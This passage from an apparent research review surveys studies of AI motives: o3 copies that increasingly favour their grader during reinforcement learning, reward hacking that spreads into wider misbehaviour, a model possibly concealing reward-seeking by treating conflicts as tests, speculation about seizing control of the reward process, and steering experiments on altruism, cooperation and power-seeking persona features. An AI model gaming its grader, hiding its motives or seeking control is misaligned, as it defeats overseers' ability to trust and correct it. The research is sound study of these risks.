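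Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether computer code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the o3 copies increasingly chose what the grader preferred as training went on, whether the documents set that preference against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little during training when two of the other parties disagreed, so it had not just become more responsive to everything it read. The shift toward the grader was uneven, and on some tasks it was small or uncertain.

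The design also reduces the problem of imitation, because Højmark and colleagues' documents described only what each party wanted, not whose wishes an AI followed. In the Pangolin experiment, the documents described what an AI did, and the model copied it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. The measurement usually identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did so.

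Models that had learned to cheat for reward were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences. On a test of coding style, training that rewarded hacking increased the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Some models may also hide this tendency. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. If it did so to pass the test, it would have looked less interested in reward than it was.

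In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues saw instrumental reasoning decline in the same model family, so Olmo's reinforcement learning seems to have encouraged neither tendency. The results may differ from o3's because OpenAI's training run was longer, more varied or easier to cheat in. The o3 copies also differ from OpenAI's released model, which went through safety training.

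Models trained in environments with loopholes can learn to exploit them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with such loopholes, including one in which a model could tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. It is less clear how far this behaviour spreads. The open-model experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reliably produced reward hacking, but the hacking led to severe misbehaviour elsewhere in only some evaluations.

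A model can seek reward without seeking power. For example, a model that switches to single quotation marks to get a higher score from a grader gains no control over anyone. Reward-seeking could become dangerous if the model found that influencing the grader improved its scores, and Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that an extreme reward-seeker would try to seize control of the reward process. It would then be seeking control as a means to reward, as the instrumental account predicts.

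A model might also please the grader for another purpose, such as preventing further training from changing its current goals. Højmark and colleagues' measurement cannot distinguish this from wanting the grader's approval for its own sake. The two motives would lead to different behaviour once the grader had no influence over the model, because a model with an ulterior goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour because they lead to high scores, though it is far from certain that models will develop them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses how such motives might lead to human disempowerment, and calls its own analysis inherently speculative.

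### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from one batch of training:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those attempts scored. The constant κη sets the speed of learning, and Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale. If two behaviours score equally well but one appears in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%, Δθ is 20 times as large for the first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

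The formula suggests that the two accounts of power-seeking describe different parts of one process. Human writing and earlier post-training affect how often a model tries to gain power before reinforcement learning begins (π), and the tasks determine how well those attempts are rewarded (Ā). If either is zero, reinforcement learning does not increase power-seeking. A model that can play many ambitious characters may therefore never become ambitious if its tasks don't reward ambition. Rewards for gaining power also have no effect on a model that never tries to gain it. The Beam report found that behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts behaviour afterwards, but that its frequency can change dramatically in between.

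In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it prevail even when it starts out very rare.

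As a simplified example, suppose a model trains for 100 rounds, and a habit becomes 10% more common relative to the alternatives each round it earns a reward. A trick that works on only one task starts out a hundred times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. If all 100 rounds use that task, both habits grow equally, and the trick remains a hundred times as common.

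Now suppose each round uses a different task with its own trick. Each trick grows for one round, while the general strategy grows in all 100, by a total factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. It ends up about 125 times as common as any trick. The example leaves out the advantage that common habits have in the Beam formula, which would slow the general strategy down at first.

Power-seeking might spread in the same way, since it is also useful for many tasks. But every reinforcement learning task has a grader, while only some offer money, allies or computers to control. A model trained mostly on mathematics and programming, as in much of today's reasoning training, gets constant practice at seeking reward from graders and rather little at gaining power. Training on simulated companies and long computer-use tasks would change this balance, so the results from o3 and OLMo may not carry over to models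 trained that way.

The same process can spread good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models then behaved better on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement survived attempts to undermine it. Varied training reinforces whatever the rewarded behaviours have in common, so developers can try to reward behaviours that share honesty or restraint.

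### A motive with no close human model

People try to please those who judge them. Students learn what will be in the exam to get a degree, and employees flatter the manager who decides their bonus to get more money. They would usually stop if this didn't work. A language model that gets a high score receives nothing it can spend or enjoy. The reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model's parameters, and it need not be included in the model's input.

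It is also odd that the late o3 copy sided with an automatic grader against the leaders of the company that built the grader. A human equivalent would be an employee who defies the company's owners to score well on a form they designed, without expecting a pay rise. Such people may exist, but they don't appear in human writing often enough for us to expect a model to learn the trait from it.

The early and late copies of o3 came from the same training run, so both began with the same human text. They differed in the amount of reinforcement learning, and sensitivity to the grader grew with it. This looks more like a trained habit than a trait that the model simply absorbed from people. But the training text includes a good deal of research on AI systems that game their rewards, so reinforcement learning might still have selected a persona, such as an exam candidate who will do anything for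 marks or a fictional AI obsessed with reward.

Combining this method with Tice and colleagues' would separate the two sources better. Researchers could train one copy of a model on stories about AI systems that obsess over their scores and another on stories about AI systems that ignore them, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. If both copies ended up equally focused on satisfying the grader, the rewards would be the main cause. If only the first copy did, even this rather inhuman motive would depend on what people had written about machines.

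## Evidence from inside the models

A model that gives away half of its $100 may care about equality, or it may have learned that "50" is the usual answer. Its choices alone often can't show which is true. Some researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it reads the game and decides. They look for a pattern that correlates with generosity or malice, change it, and see whether the model's choices change too.

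### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for a trait, researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. They then average the activations for each set and subtract:

direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

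Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for generous answers and (1, 1) for selfish ones. The direction is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes them. If a neutral prompt produces activations of (2, 4), adding the direction changes them to (4, 4). Removing the part along the direction instead leaves (0, 4). Steering means adding or subtracting a direction.

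*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that if a direction controls a behaviour, adding it should produce or strengthen the behaviour, and removing it should weaken the behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without researchers having to choose a trait in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most, or from the words it makes the model more likely to write.

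Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering had the intended effect on average but often the opposite effect on individual prompts. In a thesis from the same year, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun tried to steer Llama 2 on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was most reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. When they were scattered, their average described the trait poorly. A failed attempt to steer a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

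### Features that change giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for features behind dictator-game choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They described the model in the prompt as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and kept every other word the same. It gave away 49.1% of $100 with the word "generous", 22.1% with "selfish" and 46.4% with neither. The word "generous" made little difference, so comparing the generous and selfish prompts mostly captures how a selfish character differs from the model's usual behaviour.

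They repeated the comparison with eight variations, such as different sums of money or "egoistic" instead of "selfish", and kept only features that differed consistently. From more than eight million features, they selected the 2,048 with the largest differences. These were concentrated in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but gave the features the values they had under the selfish one. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively active on mathematics and logic problems. Changing these lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing 327 features that were more active on quicker tasks, such as judging the mood of a film review, lowered it by 1.0 point. Changing a random set of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points.

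They also combined the two groups into a single direction and used it with the neutral prompt. Adding the direction moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards nothing. It had similar effects in games that hadn't been used to find it. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when the direction was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted. Ultimatum offers and contributions to a public good also rose and fell as expected.

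However, altruism may be the wrong name for this direction. When the model played the responder in the ultimatum game, adding the direction raised the lowest offer it would accept. A responder who cares about the proposer should accept less, because a rejection costs the proposer most of the money. Demanding more is better explained by a preference for equal shares, and corresponds to a higher alpha in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

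The direction might even partly represent certain numbers. All of these games asked for an amount, and the larger amount was always the more generous or equal one. Some of the features mainly made the model more likely to write "zero" or "50". Zhang and colleagues' word list includes "0" and "small" as signs of self-interest, and "50" and "middle" as signs of fairness. They found that the direction hardly changed the answers to three well-known arithmetic puzzles, but it may have little effect when the model already gives one answer a high probability. Asking the dictator how much it would keep would be a better check, because a more generous model should then give a smaller number.

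The results are also evidence against guilt as the reason for giving. About 90% of the emotion-related features promoted negative words such as "sad" and "hate", and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these features may have more to do with avoiding states such as guilt than with the pleasure of doing good. But changing them had little effect on giving, while changing the features that promoted words such as "split" and "zero" had a large effect.

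### A direction from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, answer 50 dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping co-workers, sometimes altruistically and sometimes not. Adding the direction they derived from these answers raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Because the direction came from written answers about helping people rather than from games, it is unlikely to represent only a number.

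Subtracting the altruism direction worked less well. The model became slightly less generous at first, but its gifts rose again when Sun and Zhang subtracted the direction more strongly. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may be separate directions instead of two ends of one scale.

Steering also affected the model's words more reliably than its choices. Sun and Zhang added a direction for forgiveness while the model played a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, often around $30. A second model, acting as a judge, still rated the answers as more forgiving. Researchers who judge a steered motive by the tone of the answers could therefore report a change that the choices contradict.

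They also found partly separate directions for the model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others. The larger amounts sent in Zhang and colleagues' trust game could reflect either.

### Cooperation triggered by words

Another study looked for a social motive inside a model and found something closer to a reaction to particular words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied Llama-3-8B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They estimated how likely the model was to cooperate or defect after each layer. Defecting was more likely for the first three quarters of the layers, then the probability of cooperating rose to 95% before falling to 39% after the last layer. By fixing the activations along one direction at different values, they could move the final probability of cooperating anywhere from 0%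 to about 93%.

The swing is weak evidence of a cooperative impulse that the model restrains at the last moment, because it occurred after 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected, when a player who reciprocates would defect again. It also disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the two actions "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often four models cooperated when they played against copies of themselves and answered without reasoning.

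| Model | Named as a prisoner's dilemma | Neutral description, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Neutral description, "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The three larger models always cooperated when the action had its usual name, but about half the time or less when it didn't. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral names, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%. Affonso's experiment used arbitrary letters for the actions, so the usual name can't explain why the large Claude models cooperated there.

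The direction does not represent a general wish to cooperate either. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting the stag together, pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more likely to hunt a hare alone. The method was also sensitive to the choice of prompts. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the search with new ones, they consistently found a different direction, and fixing the activations along it had much less effect.

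Llama-3-70B had the strongest final leaning towards cooperation, at 82%, but it almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. This contradicts the paper's claim that the models' final leanings match how often they cooperate when they reason this way. The claim is based on a misreading of the paper's own measure, on which zero means constant defection.

In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the swing towards cooperation was even stronger, and the last layer did not reverse it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model learned this tendency before post-training, and that post-training then restrained it. Training chatbots to be agreeable therefore can't be the only source of cooperative answers, although in this model the inherited tendency may be little more than an association with a word.

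### Villains and consultants

There is better evidence that models draw on human characters when they behave badly. It comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model hostile in general. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Strengthening the most influential feature they found made the model more hostile, and weakening it made the model less so. In the base model, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this feature most, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

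Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on four smaller models. They trained some versions of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and others on good advice, then compared their features. Of the 126 features they chose to test, 25 could make the models trained on good advice give harmful or hostile answers. The strongest feature produced such answers 62% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, whereas harmful training had produced them at most 35% of the time. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

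Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many fictional villains and accounts of domination and coercive control. Training models on such documents did not reliably make them hostile, even when the documents were presented as answers to a user. Models did become hostile, in up to 10% of responses, when they were trained on new questions and answers that another model had written from the same material. Vetter and colleagues suggest that this training may attach an existing character to the assistant instead of creating a new one. The documents came from a public collection because the models' real training text is secret, so the search shows what kind of writing matches the features but not where the models learned them.

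In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for several character traits, including evil and sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. Marks and colleagues report that adding one of these directions produces the trait. Prompts and training data can also move a model along the same direction. The "evil" direction breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to examples of them in ordinary training text.

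The assistant's more pleasant traits seem to have similar origins. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and compared the activations. In every model, the characters differed most along a range from fantastical ones, such as ghosts and bards, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants, and the ordinary assistant was near the professional end. They defined the Assistant axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average for the other characters. Of 240 traits, generosity was among the five most similar to the assistant in two of the models, and pettiness was among the five least similar in two.

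Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training by taking it from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and adding it to their base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, their completions described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

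Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful people the base model could already imitate. This fits the persona-inheritance account and makes it more plausible that post-training selected generosity rather than created it. But Lu and colleagues did not have the models play economic games, so they don't show that moving along the axis changes how much a model gives. The axis also measures how far a persona is from the usual assistant, not how good it is. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

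### What a shared feature can show

If the same feature responds to a villain's speech and to a model's own threats, the model represents the two in similar terms, but it doesn't necessarily share the villain's motives. A historian can understand conquest without wanting to conquer anyone. A model that sought power purely as a means to another goal would probably also use human concepts of control and deception, because it learned those concepts from its training text. Shared features are therefore also compatible with the instrumental-convergence account.

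Another limitation of steering experiments is that a direction can increase a model's giving when researchers add it, even if it isn't what normally causes the model to give. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite a 2026 experiment by Ji Ma in which even directions for demographic characteristics changed giving in the dictator game.

To show that Llama's usual gift of 46% depends on the features they found, Zhang and colleagues would have to switch those features off under the neutral prompt and see whether giving falls. Subtracting their direction is a different test because it pushes the model towards the selfish character. Even if giving fell with the features off, the result would not show whether they represent concern for the recipient or a rule about equal shares.

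### Features that are easier to find

Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from the base model may be easier to interpret than features that first form in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even if new ones were common, and the persona-inheritance account would look better supported than it is. They compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

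The choice of method can make the bias worse. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder learned its dictionary from the base model, so it could easily miss a concept that appeared only in post-training. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows only which existing features became stronger or weaker. Zhang and colleagues began with the words "generous" and "selfish", so their method is poorly suited to finding a motive that has no human name.

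The o3 copies that became more sensitive to their grader seem to have a motive with no close human equivalent, so a search for familiar personality traits might miss it. Researchers could instead compare the activations of the early and late copies without choosing a trait first. For such comparisons, Vetter and colleagues suggest crosscoders, autoencoders that learn a single dictionary of features for two models and can reveal features present in only one.

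### Searches for spite and power-seeking

None of these experiments tested for spite in the strict sense. The closest is *IDEEA* (2026), which steers dictator-game choices towards several traits, including competitiveness. It describes a competitive player as one who wants the largest advantage over the other player, which is closer to seeking rank than to spite.

There is more evidence about power, although Vetter and colleagues found it while searching for the causes of hostility in general. Most of the features that produced hostile answers involved the pursuit of power and control. They labelled one "Machiavellian Strategist" and another "Megalomaniacal Declarations". When they strengthened the second, Gemma 2 wrote, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Weakening the same feature in versions of Gemma 2 given harmful training cut the share of misaligned answers from 17–28% to about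 1%.

These features make the persona-inheritance account more plausible, because they link talk of power to a recognisable kind of human villain. But the models only answered eight open-ended questions and had no chance to take control of anything.

Researchers could test how the same features affect behaviour by weakening them while a model works on a task that offers both control that helps with the task and control that doesn't. If the model still took the useful control but stopped taking the rest, the features would seem to represent a preference for power for its own sake. If it stopped taking both, they might represent control in general, which a model would need for any plan that involves control.
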